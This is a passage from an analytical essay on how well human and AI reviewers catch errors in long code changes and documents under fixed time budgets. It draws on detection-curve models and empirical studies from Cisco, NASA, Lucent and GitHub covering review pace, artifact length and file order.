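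Most reviewers probably fall between perfect reading and random search, since they read in order but miss some errors. With a budget sufficient for one perfect reading, a reviewer could instead read everything twice and catch half of the errors each time. If the readings are independent, they catch 75% in total. Four faster readings that each catch a quarter of the errors would find 68%, close to the 63% found by random search. Reading in order therefore helps less when each reading catches fewer errors. For long artifacts, the difference hardly matters, because the best case leaves 14 errors in 3,200 lines and random search leaves 14.1.

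Neither bound accounts for systematic gaps in review. A reviewer who always runs out of time before reaching the last files can do worse than random search if those files contain more errors than the rest.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured a detection curve for an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked one-page briefs that each contained nine financial figures, one of them wrong, and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' statements. It caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the wrong figures with zero, one, three and nine lookups, with 25 briefs at each limit. An exponential curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, but it implied about 28%, 62% and 94% for one, three and nine lookups. A reviewer that reads in order and recognizes each error it meets will score 100% if it can check every item, as it could here with nine lookups. Four hours of review isn't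 enough to check every item in a 3,200-line change.

In *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2006) considered several curves for how the chance of missing a software defect depends on effort, and acknowledged that he lacked the data to choose between them. They included an exponential curve, a straight line, which he suggested might fit reading in a review, and a constant. The constant was for tools that search code for known bug patterns and either recognize a pattern or don't, regardless of effort. If such a tool scans the whole artifact, it misses the same share of errors at every length, so the number it misses grows in proportion to length.

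The fourth curve is S-shaped, so the reviewer detects few errors until they have spent enough time to understand the material. This is the worst case for long artifacts. For example, if the chance of missing an error is e^(−(a/L)²) and the covered length is again 400 lines, the reviewer finds 1.3 errors in 400 lines, 0.9 in 800 and only 0.25 in 3,200, because they never spend long enough on any passage to understand it. They would find more errors by reading just 400 of the 3,200 lines properly, which is one argument for spot checks.

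### When density or hours change with length

The table assumes constant density. If density instead falls with length as *L* to the power −*g*, the elasticity becomes

1 − g + a/L

Escaped errors then grow less than proportionally with length once *g* exceeds a/L. The decline in density that Syer and colleagues found in Mozilla's larger modules corresponds to a *g* of about 0.63. With a covered length of 400 lines, the lower density would outweigh the hurried reading only in artifacts longer than about 630 lines. At 3,200 lines, the elasticity would be about 0.5, and doubling the length again would add roughly 37% to the escaped errors. In the GPT-4o biographies, density rose with length, which corresponds to a *g* of about −0.34 and raises the elasticity by about 0.34 at every length.

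The maximum number of errors a reviewer can find is still density times covered length. If density keeps falling as artifacts get longer, the reviewer eventually finds fewer errors even though more are present.

If the budget grows in proportion to length, a/L doesn't change, so the escaped share stays constant. To keep the number of escaped errors at a fixed *U*, the reviewer needs a covered length of

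a = L × ln(dL/U)

Four hours of review left 3 escaped errors in the 1,000-line change. Holding escapes at 3 takes about 12.6 hours for 2,000 lines and 34 hours for 4,000, so doubling the length roughly triples the hours. Few teams will grant that much time, so the more realistic options are to accept more escaped errors, shorten the artifact, or increase the number of lines an hour of review can cover.

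### Tired reviewers

Fatigue affects these results less than one might expect. Because the reviewer spends four hours on every artifact, they are about as tired after a short one as after a long one. Fatigue reduces the length covered in both cases but does not change the escape formula.

A reviewer's slowdown matters when the budget grows. If a reviewer covers 20% less in each hour than in the one before, eight consecutive hours cover only 1.41 times as much as four, and even an endless session would cover less than 1.7 times as much. For the 2,000-line change, doubling the hours would leave 8 or 9 errors undetected, rather than the 6 expected at a constant pace.

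Dividing the hours among several people avoids some of this. In *More testers*, an experiment in which 130 students tested software by hand, five people who used 10 hours in total found 71% more defects than one person who used 9.9 hours. Under the exponential law, equally able testers who did not tire would have found the same number either way. But the gain may not come from reduced fatigue, because five people also notice different things. Testing a running program also differs from reading its code.

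A reviewer may also need time to get oriented in a long artifact before searching for errors. Suppose orientation takes half an hour per 1,000 lines, and the reviewer then covers 300 lines an hour. This multiplies the missed share by about 1.16 at every length, so doubling the length still increases escaped errors by the same factor as it would without orientation time. The pattern holds up to 8,000 lines, where orientation takes all four hours and the reviewer finds nothing.

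### Easy and hard errors

A misspelled name is easier to catch than a subtle timing fault, but so far all errors have been treated as equally easy to catch. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a covered length of 700 lines, and the other half are hard, with a covered length of 100 lines. The average covered length is still 400 lines.

| Lines | Escaped, all errors alike | Escaped, easy and hard mixed | Hard errors among the mixed escapes |
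|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 95% |
| 400 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 82% |
| 800 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 68% |
| 1,600 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 59% |
| 3,200 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 55% |

The mixture greatly raises the estimate of escaped errors for short artifacts but barely changes it for long ones. Going from 200 to 400 lines now multiplies escaped errors by 3.0 instead of 5.4, because the simple formula's estimate for the short artifact was too low. Escaped errors still grow more than proportionally with length.

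The kind of error that goes undetected also changes with length. In a 200-line change, almost all the errors the reviewer misses are hard to see. In a 3,200-line change, nearly half are easy errors that the same person would probably have caught in a shorter one. More time or a second reader would catch many of these, but the hard errors in a short change may need a different method.

In the extreme case, the reviewer would never find some errors, however long they looked. *What probability distribution describes search?* accounts for this with a ceiling on the detection probability, because soldiers with unlimited time still often fail to find a target. If a reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognize a fifth of the errors, they miss that fifth whatever the output's length, and the number missed this way grows in proportion to the number of errors present. The escape formula applies only to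 the other four-fifths.

### Contradictions between distant passages

Some errors are inconsistencies between two passages that each look fine when read alone. For example, one function returns a distance in metres and another, 1,500 lines later, treats it as feet.

An artifact with *n* passages has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of passages. Ten passages form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair has the same small chance of containing a contradiction, the expected number of contradictions is about *c* × *L*², where *L* is the artifact's length and *c* is a constant that depends on the agent and the task.

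To catch a contradiction, the reviewer has to examine both passages. If examining one is independent of examining the other, and each has the probability given by the exponential law, the chance of catching the contradiction is at most (1 − e^(−a/L))². The real chance is lower because the reviewer must also remember the first passage when they reach the second. The next table uses the same covered length of 400 lines and an assumed average of one contradiction per 800 lines.

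| Lines | Contradictions present | Found at best | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 800 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 0.22 | 15.8 |

The number of undetected contradictions more than quadruples each time the output doubles in length. As before, the number the reviewer finds has a ceiling, which is now *c* × *a*², or 0.25. Contradictions are a minor problem at 400 lines compared with the 2 ordinary errors. By 3,200 lines, they are as numerous as ordinary errors, and the reviewer catches about 1 in 70 contradictions.

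The assumption that any two passages can conflict is probably too pessimistic for well-organized work. If each function in a program interacts with only five others, however large the program gets, the number of pairs that matter grows in proportion to length. Work whose parts share many definitions and assumptions, such as a long proof or a financial model, is closer to the quadratic case. Serval's ledger experiment, which tested one small model on an artificial task, gives some support for the quadratic case. In a run of 400 records, those in the second half have on average three times as many predecessors to be confused with as those in the first half, so duplicate errors should be three times as frequent if any two records can conflict. They were almost six times as frequent in the second half as in the first.

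The closest evidence on human detection comes from the Chromium OS project. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (2021) compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. The strongest of nine predictors was the number of directories a change touched; reviewers were more likely to miss the defect when there were more. Longer reviews were more likely to catch it. Changes that touch more directories also tend to be larger and require more knowledge to understand, so the result doesn't isolate contradictions.

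Over short distances, an inconsistency can even make an error easier to spot. In Lijo's briefs, some of the wrong figures belonged to another company and so appeared twice on the page. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Each page had only nine figures, which could all be seen at once. For long artifacts, it makes sense to leave comparisons to a program where possible. For example, a type checker can compare a function's declared inputs with every call to it without using any of the reviewer's time.

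### Measuring the covered length

The reviewer knows the artifact's length, the hours and the number of errors found. Density has to come from complete audits of past outputs. The same audits can supply the covered length if someone has already reviewed those outputs under the normal time limit. If the review caught a share *s* of the errors that the full audit established, then

a = −L × ln(1 − s)

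If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 errors in a 1,000-line change, the estimated covered length is about 1,200 lines. With so few errors, a 95% confidence interval for the true share caught runs from about 35% to 93%, which puts the covered length between about 430 and 2,700 lines. Catching 70 of 100 errors across ten such changes narrows that range to roughly 920 to 1,550 lines. Planted errors are an easier source of data, but Lijo warns that they can overstate detection.

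The result applies only to a particular reviewer and kind of work. In one experiment in *What probability distribution describes search?*, 42 observers looked for targets in two sets of images. The fastest search rates for the two sets were 85% and 75% above average. If a team measures covered length on its best reviewer, it will overestimate how safe the other members' reviews are.

A wrong value for the covered length is hardest to notice in small changes, where it throws off the estimate of escaped errors by the largest percentage. Suppose a team believes the covered length is 400 lines and it is really 300. In 200-line changes, the reviewer finds an average of 0.78 errors instead of the expected 0.86. Nobody will notice that difference, but 65% more errors escape than the team thinks. In 3,200-line changes, the reviewer finds a noticeable 24% fewer errors than expected, but only 3% more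 errors escape than the team estimated.

A shortfall in long artifacts still doesn't prove that the covered length is too high, because an error density 24% lower than expected would produce the same shortfall. If the density is lower, about 10.8 errors escape from each 3,200-line change, compared with 14.6 if the covered length is too high. A full audit of a few long artifacts can show which explanation is right.

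The team should also calculate the covered length separately for short and long artifacts, using the same number of hours. If the law holds, the values agree apart from chance. In the example with easy and hard errors, the value rises from about 230 lines in 200-line artifacts to 390 in 3,200-line ones, so a team that measured it only on short work would underestimate how many errors it finds in long work. A value that falls with length is more worrying, though some decline is normal if the reviewer reads short artifacts in order and almost perfectly. A steep decline suggests that long artifacts take time to understand, or that the reviewer can't keep distant passages in mind. In either case, an estimate based on short work will leave out many of the errors that escape review.

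## Setting the reading speed and the amount read at once

A reviewer with four hours for a 2,000-line change can read all of it at 500 lines an hour, or read 800 lines at 200 an hour and leave the rest unread. Common advice is to take the slower pace, reading fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour and no more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Some versions are stricter, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats a limit of 200 lines an hour.

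Many reviewers don't have time to follow this advice on long changes. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) surveyed people who write software for research and found that 84% of respondents spent up to five hours a week on code review. At 200 lines an hour, they could review at most 1,000 lines a week, so a 2,000-line change would take at least two weeks. Yet 29% said they review large or very large changes at one time. Whether they should slow down depends on the evidence for the limits.

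### The Cisco study

The usual limits come from a study at the networking company Cisco that ended in May 2006. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software for ten months. They commented on the code in a web-based tool, which recorded the length of each review, the hours spent and the defects logged. The data cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. This is more than three times the maximum the study recommended, although a few very large reviews may have raised the average.

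Smart Bear Software, which sold the tool, ran the study. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the magazine Dr. Dobb's that the study examined lightweight review "using our tool". The consultant Jack Ganssle wrote in a review that the resulting book promotes the product, though he thought the authors were wise to keep the sales material to the last chapter. The company's interest is clearest in its claim that lightweight review works as well as formal inspection and takes far less time. The study could not support this claim because nobody formally inspected the same code as a control. For the limits on size and pace, which would apply to any tool, the way the company measured effectiveness is a bigger concern than its commercial interest.

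*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post that quotes the study at length, explains how the analysts counted defects. They didn't fully trust the tool's defect log, so they read the discussions from about 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. The count probably includes many readability improvements, since *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research in which most review findings concerned how easy code is to understand and change.

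Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines in the sampled reviews. They found none in 61% of the reviews and between 10 and 130 per 1,000 lines in the rest. The limits on size and pace come from comparing these densities. In reviews of fewer than 200 lines, reviewers often found several times the average number of defects per 1,000 lines. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per 1,000 lines than average, and those who read more than 450 found fewer than average in 87% of cases.

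The time limit has a weaker basis. The AgileConnection article derives it from the other two limits, arguing that someone who should read at most 400 lines, and at most 400 lines an hour, should stop after an hour. But a reviewer who reads 400 lines at 200 an hour stays within both limits and needs two hours. The article also cites the general observation that concentration declines after 60 to 90 minutes, and the blog post mentions a sharp drop in the Cisco data after about an hour. But reviewers may find fewer defects in the second hour because they found the easy ones in the first.

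### Why found density falls with length

The Cisco analysts used found density as their measure of how well a review worked. It equals

found density = errors found per hour / lines read per hour

Suppose a reviewer finds 15 errors an hour at any pace, which is the rate that Smart Bear tells teams to expect. The found density is then 50 per 1,000 lines at a pace of 300 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. The reviewer finds the same number of errors every hour, but a chart of found density against pace still shows a steep decline. The same happens with length if each review takes one hour:

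| Lines reviewed in one hour | Errors found | Found density per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 150 |
| 200 | 15 | 75 |
| 400 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 800 | 15 | 18.8 |

The density halves each time the length doubles, with no length at which the reviewer suddenly can't cope, so one could put the limit almost anywhere on the steep part of the curve. The AgileConnection article says density dropped dramatically above 200 lines, while a Smart Bear paper that makes the same argument says it drops off beyond 300.

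If all the code has the same error density, a reviewer who finds 15 errors in 800 lines has missed a larger share than one who finds 15 in 200 lines. But if each review took one hour, the reviewer of the longer change also had a quarter of the time per line. With four hours, they might have found 60 errors, the same number per line as in the 200-line review. The decline in errors found per line therefore can't show whether length would have reduced detection if the review time had grown too.

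Smart Bear concluded that reviewers found defects at a constant hourly rate. Its main evidence was that 94% of reviews, regardless of size, found fewer than 20 defects an hour. That evidence is weaker because 61% of reviews found nothing, so their rate was zero. If both percentages describe the same reviews, about 15% of the reviews that found any defects found 20 or more an hour. Smart Bear also said that reviews of short changes sometimes had much higher rates. The rate may have been roughly constant for longer changes, but the published figures don't establish this.

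The study found no clear relation between the length of a change and how fast people read it. If speed and hourly yield had both been unrelated to length, found density would not have fallen with length. So the high densities in short changes must come from higher hourly yields, chance, or both.

When changes are very short, chance alone can make the density of found defects vary widely. If reviewers find an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines at every length, a 20-line change has 0.64 findings on average. If findings occur independently, about 53% of such reviews find nothing. The rest find at least one defect, which in 20 lines is a density of at least 50 per 1,000. A chart would show many short reviews at zero and many far above the average, even though length made no difference.

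Smart Bear interpreted a low found density as poor reviewing in long reviews, but as a sign of clean code in reviews where the author had annotated the code to explain it to the reviewer. It reasoned that authors who explain their work tend to notice their own mistakes. About 15% of reviews had such annotations. Their found density was at most 30 per 1,000 lines, and the most common result was no defects.

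The company checked 300 annotated reviews and reported that reviewers had often argued with the annotations and looked at other code, which is evidence against the idea that the annotations had made them less careful. The blogger remained sceptical because the study did not show how many defects reviewers caught in the annotated lines. Coding agents also usually summarise their changes. These summaries give reviewers a similar shortcut, but the agent may not have rechecked its work while writing them.

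### What slower reading catches

A better test of pace counts the errors reviewers missed as well as those they found. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) did this in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* for two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The data came from the Personal Software Process, in which developers review their own work and record their time and every defect they find. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for developers' ability and other parts of the process. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half of those in code reviews.

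This is the best evidence here that pace itself matters, because it doesn't depend on the density of defects found. It also separates pace from length better than the Cisco study. In an earlier dissertation on similar data, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) modelled the share of defects that a review removed. His models included both program length and review time per 1,000 lines, so they didn't simply attribute the effect of length to pace.

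The figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Paulk calculated the share caught out of all the recorded defects present at the time of the review, including those found later in compiling and testing. Defects that nobody ever found aren't in that total. The developers also chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful in ways the models didn't account for. They were checking programs they had just written, so they already knew what the code should do, while a person reviewing an AI-written change has to work that out first. However, people also tend to overlook their own mistakes.

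On these figures, even a reviewer who keeps to the strictest limit can miss almost half of the defects in code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), another analysis of data from these courses, found that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design, a little less than Kemerer and Paulk's figure for slow design reviews. It also seems hard to keep to 200 lines an hour, since Paulk found that teams that consistently hold reviews may still read faster than recommended.

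### Effort and length in 340 reviews

With a fixed budget, the more relevant question is what happens when length grows and the review hours don't. *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) comes close to this question with data from 340 reviews at a Lucent site in Nuremberg (145 of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code). The data for each review included the artifact's length, the reviewers' total preparation hours, and the number of defects found.

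They used path analysis, a form of regression that splits the influence of one quantity on another into a direct part and a part that passes through a third quantity. For example, a longer document can lead to more findings directly, because it contains more defects, or indirectly, because people spend more time on it. All quantities were on a logarithmic scale. The coefficients are standardized, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that when the first quantity rises by one standard deviation, the second tends to rise by half a standard deviation, with the other factors in the model held constant.

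| Type of review | Effort on defects found | Length on effort | Length on defects found, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Designs | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Code | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For code, the total effect of length on the number of findings was 0.29, of which about 0.16 (0.29 × 0.56) came through preparation effort and 0.13 was direct. The direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Preparation effort therefore predicted the number of findings much better than length did, except in designs, where the two were about equal. Having more reviewers doesn't fully explain this, because the relationship persisted when Laitenberger and colleagues used preparation time per reviewer.

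Reviewers spent only a little more time on longer code and specifications, so each line of a long artifact received less attention. The typical pace was already fast. The median code review covered 1,450 lines, and most reviews had three reviewers, whose combined preparation usually took between two and eight hours. Even with eight hours shared among three people, each would have had to read about 540 lines an hour to cover all the code, not counting the meeting afterwards. Reviewers found 7 defects per 1,000 lines on average, far fewer than the 32 at Cisco. The faster pace may explain part of the difference, but the two companies probably also counted different things as defects.

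The exponential detection law predicts this kind of result for hurried reviews. If the reviewer has a covered length of 400 lines and the change has 1,600, then 10% more hours should raise the number of errors found by almost 9%, while 10% more lines with the same hours should raise it by only about 1%. The Lucent coefficients are not percentages, so they aren't directly comparable to these numbers. But both imply that once reviewers are short of time, they find few additional errors in a longer artifact.

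However, the influence could also run from defects to effort. A reviewer who finds many errors has more to write down and more reason to keep looking, so bad code can cause both a long review and a long list of findings. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) avoided this problem by randomly assigning the number of reviewers in the 88 inspections described earlier, which came from another Lucent project. Inspections with one, two or four reviewers did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, even though larger teams spent more total hours. This makes the effect of effort look smaller than it does in Nuremberg. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because results varied widely between inspections and only a few had a single reviewer. The team stopped using single reviewers partway through, after those inspections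 had found the fewest defects.

### NASA's page-rate limit

NASA had guidelines for inspections, based on data from the early 1990s. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) tested them on 2,529 inspections from 81 projects. One guideline was a recommended range for the number of pages a team examines per hour of meeting. Many records were incomplete, so the comparison of page rates covers 627 inspections.

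| Period | Within the limit | Outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 15.6 defects (115 inspections) | 7.4 defects (355 inspections) |
| 1995 and later | 4.4 defects (23 inspections) | 4.1 defects (134 inspections) |

In the older projects, inspections that kept to the recommended pace found about twice as many defects on average, but in the newer ones there was practically no difference. Shull and Seaman at first found a benefit in the newer projects too, but it disappeared when they corrected the data. Some NASA centres had entered person-hours as the length of the meeting, which distorted the page rates. Only 23 of the newer inspections were within the limit, so the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit. But the older result could also have other causes, such as teams slowing down for obviously bad documents.

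For both periods combined, inspections within the limit found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. This may be a good trade for someone who can choose how many hours to spend, but it may not be for a reviewer with fixed hours, who would find fewer defects in that time and, at the slower pace, leave more of the artifact unread.

In the 36 inspections that broke NASA's two-hour limit on meetings, inspectors found 23.6 defects on average, compared with 7.1 in the 644 that followed it. They also found more defects per page, though fewer per hour of effort. This suggests that people keep finding defects after 90 minutes, even if they find them more slowly. It doesn't show that long sittings are a good idea, because some of these inspections may have consisted of several shorter meetings, and finding many defects makes a meeting last longer.

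### How much depends on the reviewer and the code

Length and pace explain only part of why some reviews find more defects than others. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) re-examined the 88 randomized inspections to see what else affected the number of defects found. Their model explained about half of the variation using the length of the code, which part of the program it belonged to, and whether two particular reviewers took part.

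From the contributions they report, the length of the code accounts for about 16% of the variation, the part of the program for 12%, and the presence of two particular reviewers, out of eleven regular ones, for a combined 18%. The arrangements the experiment varied at random, such as the number of reviewers and sessions, account for only about 2%. The effect of the part of the program is harder to interpret because the same developers usually wrote the same parts, so it may reflect who wrote the code and when.

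Preparation time correlated only weakly (0.26) with the number of defects each reviewer found. Porter and colleagues left it out of the model because they couldn't tell whether reviewers found many defects because they prepared longer, or prepared longer because they were finding many defects. Reviewers could also take as much time as they thought they needed, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when they are forced to hurry.

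A limit in lines per hour ignores most of this variation. An experienced reviewer may need ten minutes for two hundred lines of configuration and a whole morning for two hundred lines that handle simultaneous database access. The Cisco reviewers' speeds also varied widely, even when the same people reviewed the same files. A team that adopts a published pace should treat it as an average over many changes and expect individual reviews to differ from it a lot.

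### Length itself or less time per line

To isolate the effect of length, a study would have to compare short and long changes read at the same pace, and none of these studies did so directly. In the Cisco charts, the density of defects found combines the effects of length and pace. The Nuremberg model holds total effort constant, so longer artifacts get less time per line. Its small coefficient for length is therefore evidence about fixed budgets, not about long artifacts that get enough time.

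Length itself may still do some harm. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues in which the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. That share is calculated per comment rather than per line, so it avoids the bias in found density. But reviewers may have hurried through the changes with many files, or known less about some of the code. The result for directories in Chromium OS has the same weakness. Contradictions between distant passages are the clearest case where more time per line may not be enough.

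With a fixed budget, detection probably falls as outputs get longer mainly because reviewers have less time per line. Kemerer and Paulk's result supports the idea that reading speed affects detection, and the exponential law predicts a large effect. Length itself could reduce detection further, but nobody seems to know by how much.

Dividing a change into smaller ones therefore does little good unless the reviewer also gets more hours. If the agent delivers the 2,000 lines as ten changes of 200 lines, each is within the usual size limit, but a reviewer with four hours for all ten has 24 minutes for each and still reads 500 lines an hour. Splitting can even make matters worse, because opening a change and working out its purpose takes some time regardless of its size. *DeputyDev* (2025), a study of an AI review assistant at a company, attributes the higher review time per line of small pull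 requests to this kind of fixed overhead. If each change takes five minutes to open and understand, the reviewer spends 50 minutes on this for ten changes instead of five minutes for one, and then has to read about 630 lines an hour to finish within the four hours.

### Choosing a pace with fixed hours

The usual advice assumes that a slow reviewer will eventually finish. With fixed hours, they will leave part of the artifact unread, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly the share of errors they catch rises with the time they spend on each line. Suppose a 2,000-line change contains 20 evenly spread errors and the reviewer has four hours. At 200 lines an hour, they catch half of the errors in what they read, which is close to what Kemerer and Paulk found for code. In the table, the "steady" column follows the exponential law, and the "slow start" column follows the S-shaped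 curve, on which the reviewer catches little until they have understood the code.

| Lines per hour | Lines read in four hours | Errors found, steady | Errors found, slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 800 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 1,200 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

If detection is steady, reading everything at 500 lines an hour finds slightly more errors than reading 800 lines at 200. If detection starts slowly, the faster reading finds only about half as many as the slower one. A reviewer who doesn't know which case applies risks little by reading at 200, which finds less than one fewer error in the first case and almost two more in the second. Reading at 100 lines an hour does slightly worse than 200 in both cases. This assumes that the unread part contains no more errors than the rest and that its errors do no more harm.

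The NASA and Cisco data don't show which column is more accurate. In the steady column, the number of errors found per hour is nearly the same from 200 to 500 lines an hour, close to the constant yield Smart Bear reported. The slow start seems more likely for code that is unfamiliar or hard to follow. AI-written code may often be like that for its reviewer, because no colleague has worked on it and can explain the choices behind it. This is a guess, though, because none of this section's studies of pace involved AI-written code.

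For a long AI-written change, a reviewer can turn this into a plan before starting to read:

1. Multiply the available hours by 200 lines. With four hours, that is 800 lines. Mechanical changes, such as a renamed variable, can go faster and needn't count in full.

2. If the change is longer, try to change the task before changing the pace. At 200 lines an hour, 2,000 lines take ten hours. The team could grant the extra hours or ask the agent for a smaller change. A second reviewer could also take half of the code, but someone still has to check how the halves fit together.

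3. If none of this is possible, decide which lines to read at 200 an hour and record that the others got a quick look or none at all. At rates above 1,000 lines an hour, Smart Bear suspected that reviewers weren't really looking at the code, so it is more honest to mark such lines as unread than as reviewed.

4. Read for about an hour at a time, which at this pace means a batch of 200 to 300 lines. The evidence for stopping after exactly 60 or 90 minutes is weak, but a break costs little if the reviewer can easily pick up where they left off.

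5. Divide batches where the code divides naturally. It is better to read 350 lines that depend on each other in one sitting than to stop at 200 and have to reconstruct the first half the next day.

A team can test whether its reviewers need the slower pace by comparing two speeds on past changes. It should assign the speeds at random and use full audits or planted errors to measure the share of errors caught, because the number of errors found per line would favour slow reading almost automatically. To separate the effects of length and speed, the team could have people read changes of 300 and 1,200 lines at both 200 and 400 lines an hour. The reviews would take 1.5 and 6 hours at the slower speed, and 45 minutes and 3 hours at the faster one. If reviewers catch 50% of the errors in the short changes and 35% in the long ones at the same speed, length itself reduces the share caught. Reliably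 distinguishing these rates takes about 170 errors in each group. With 10 errors per 1,000 lines, that would mean more than 50 short changes at each speed, so most teams would have to plant errors or pool their results with others.

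## Spreading attention over all parts of a large change

A reviewer with four hours for a long change also has to divide that time among its files, and often does so by default, following the order in which the software lists them. GitHub and similar code review tools list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. If their attention fades as they go, their chance of catching an error depends partly on the name of the file it is in.

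### The same error in the first or the last file

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested this in a randomized online experiment. All participants reviewed the same change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, so the change was within the usual limits on batch size. The researchers planted one error in the first file and a different one in the last. For about half of the participants, they renamed the files so that the first and last swapped places. The analysis covers 106 people, who didn't know about the errors or the purpose of the study.

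One error was a missed boundary case. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was a missing "break" statement, which doubled the shipping cost for customers in the United Kingdom.

| Error | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
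| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that participants had 64% lower odds of finding the boundary error when it was in the last file rather than the first. The odds are the number of participants who found the error divided by the number who didn't, which was 34/22 (1.55) for the first file and 18/32 (0.56) for the last. The probability of finding it fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. *Does Order Matter?* misquotes the result as errors in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected, but the correct figure for that comparison is 69%.

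For the missing break, the difference was only 9 points and could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters less for this error because it is a familiar pattern, whereas finding the boundary error requires comparing the code with its documentation. One participant said they always check for a missing break because they have forgotten it in their own code. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish that position affects the two errors differently.

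Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Under the exponential detection law, the shorter time would lower the share of errors caught from 57% to about 45%. The actual share was 40%, so the difference in time may explain most of the drop, although participants may not have been reading a file the whole time it was on screen. About three-quarters of them thought a file's position had made no difference to them, so a team can't find out whether it has this problem by asking its reviewers.

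Fregnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, where files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. The correlation was weak, at about −0.2.

### What uneven attention costs

If errors are spread evenly, the best use of a fixed budget is to give every part the same time per line, because under the exponential law each further minute on a passage catches less than the one before. A moderate imbalance costs surprisingly little, though. Take the 2,000-line change with 20 errors and a reviewer who covers 300 lines an hour for four hours:

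| Hours on first half / second half | Errors found, 10 in each half | Errors found, 5 in first half and 15 in second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 / 1 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 / 3 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 4 / 0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

When errors are evenly spread, a reviewer who spends three times as long on one half as on the other finds only half an error fewer than with an equal split. The imbalance in the experiment was milder than that. Imbalance does more harm when the half that gets less time contains most of the errors. In the last column, a reviewer with the same three-to-one split finds 6.9 errors if the half with fewer errors gets more time, and 10.2 if the other half does. A reviewer therefore gains little from timing every file to the minute. It matters more to notice which parts are likely to be wrong and avoid leaving them until last by accident.

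### Later bug fixes in 330,343 pull requests

The experiment had only two errors in five short files, so it can't show how much position matters across ordinary projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for the effect in 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 GitHub projects, each with at least two files. If the next pull request that changed a file included a bug fix to it, they counted the earlier review as having probably missed a bug in that file.

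By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in position 30. With 756,814 cases, chance can't explain the rise, but it is very small. The correlation between a file's position and a later fix was 0.02, so position is almost useless for predicting whether a particular file will need a fix.

Later bug fixes are a weak proxy for missed errors. The researchers identified these fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' descriptions of their changes. Manual checks confirmed that these descriptions usually referred to bug fixes, but a fix can repair a bug that is older than the reviewed change, or adapt the code to a new requirement. Errors that nobody has discovered aren't counted. The percentages also cover only files that were changed in a later pull request, so they don't mean that reviewers missed bugs in more than half of all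 files.

Alphabetical order also isn't random. Files with shared core code may tend to come earlier in the list and may need more fixes wherever they appear. Rahman and colleagues did not account for how complex each file is or how often developers change it. They also knew only the default order, and just 42% of developers in their earlier survey said they follow it. These problems could hide a larger effect of position or make a small one appear where none exists.

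The rate of later fixes dropped sharply at one pull request size. It was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with exactly ten, and over 59% for the largest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that around ten files give reviewers enough context without overwhelming them, but they advise against making ten a target. That is sensible, since such a deep dip at one size might come from a quirk in the data, such as a series of near-identical automated changes.

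### Why commented files were no safer

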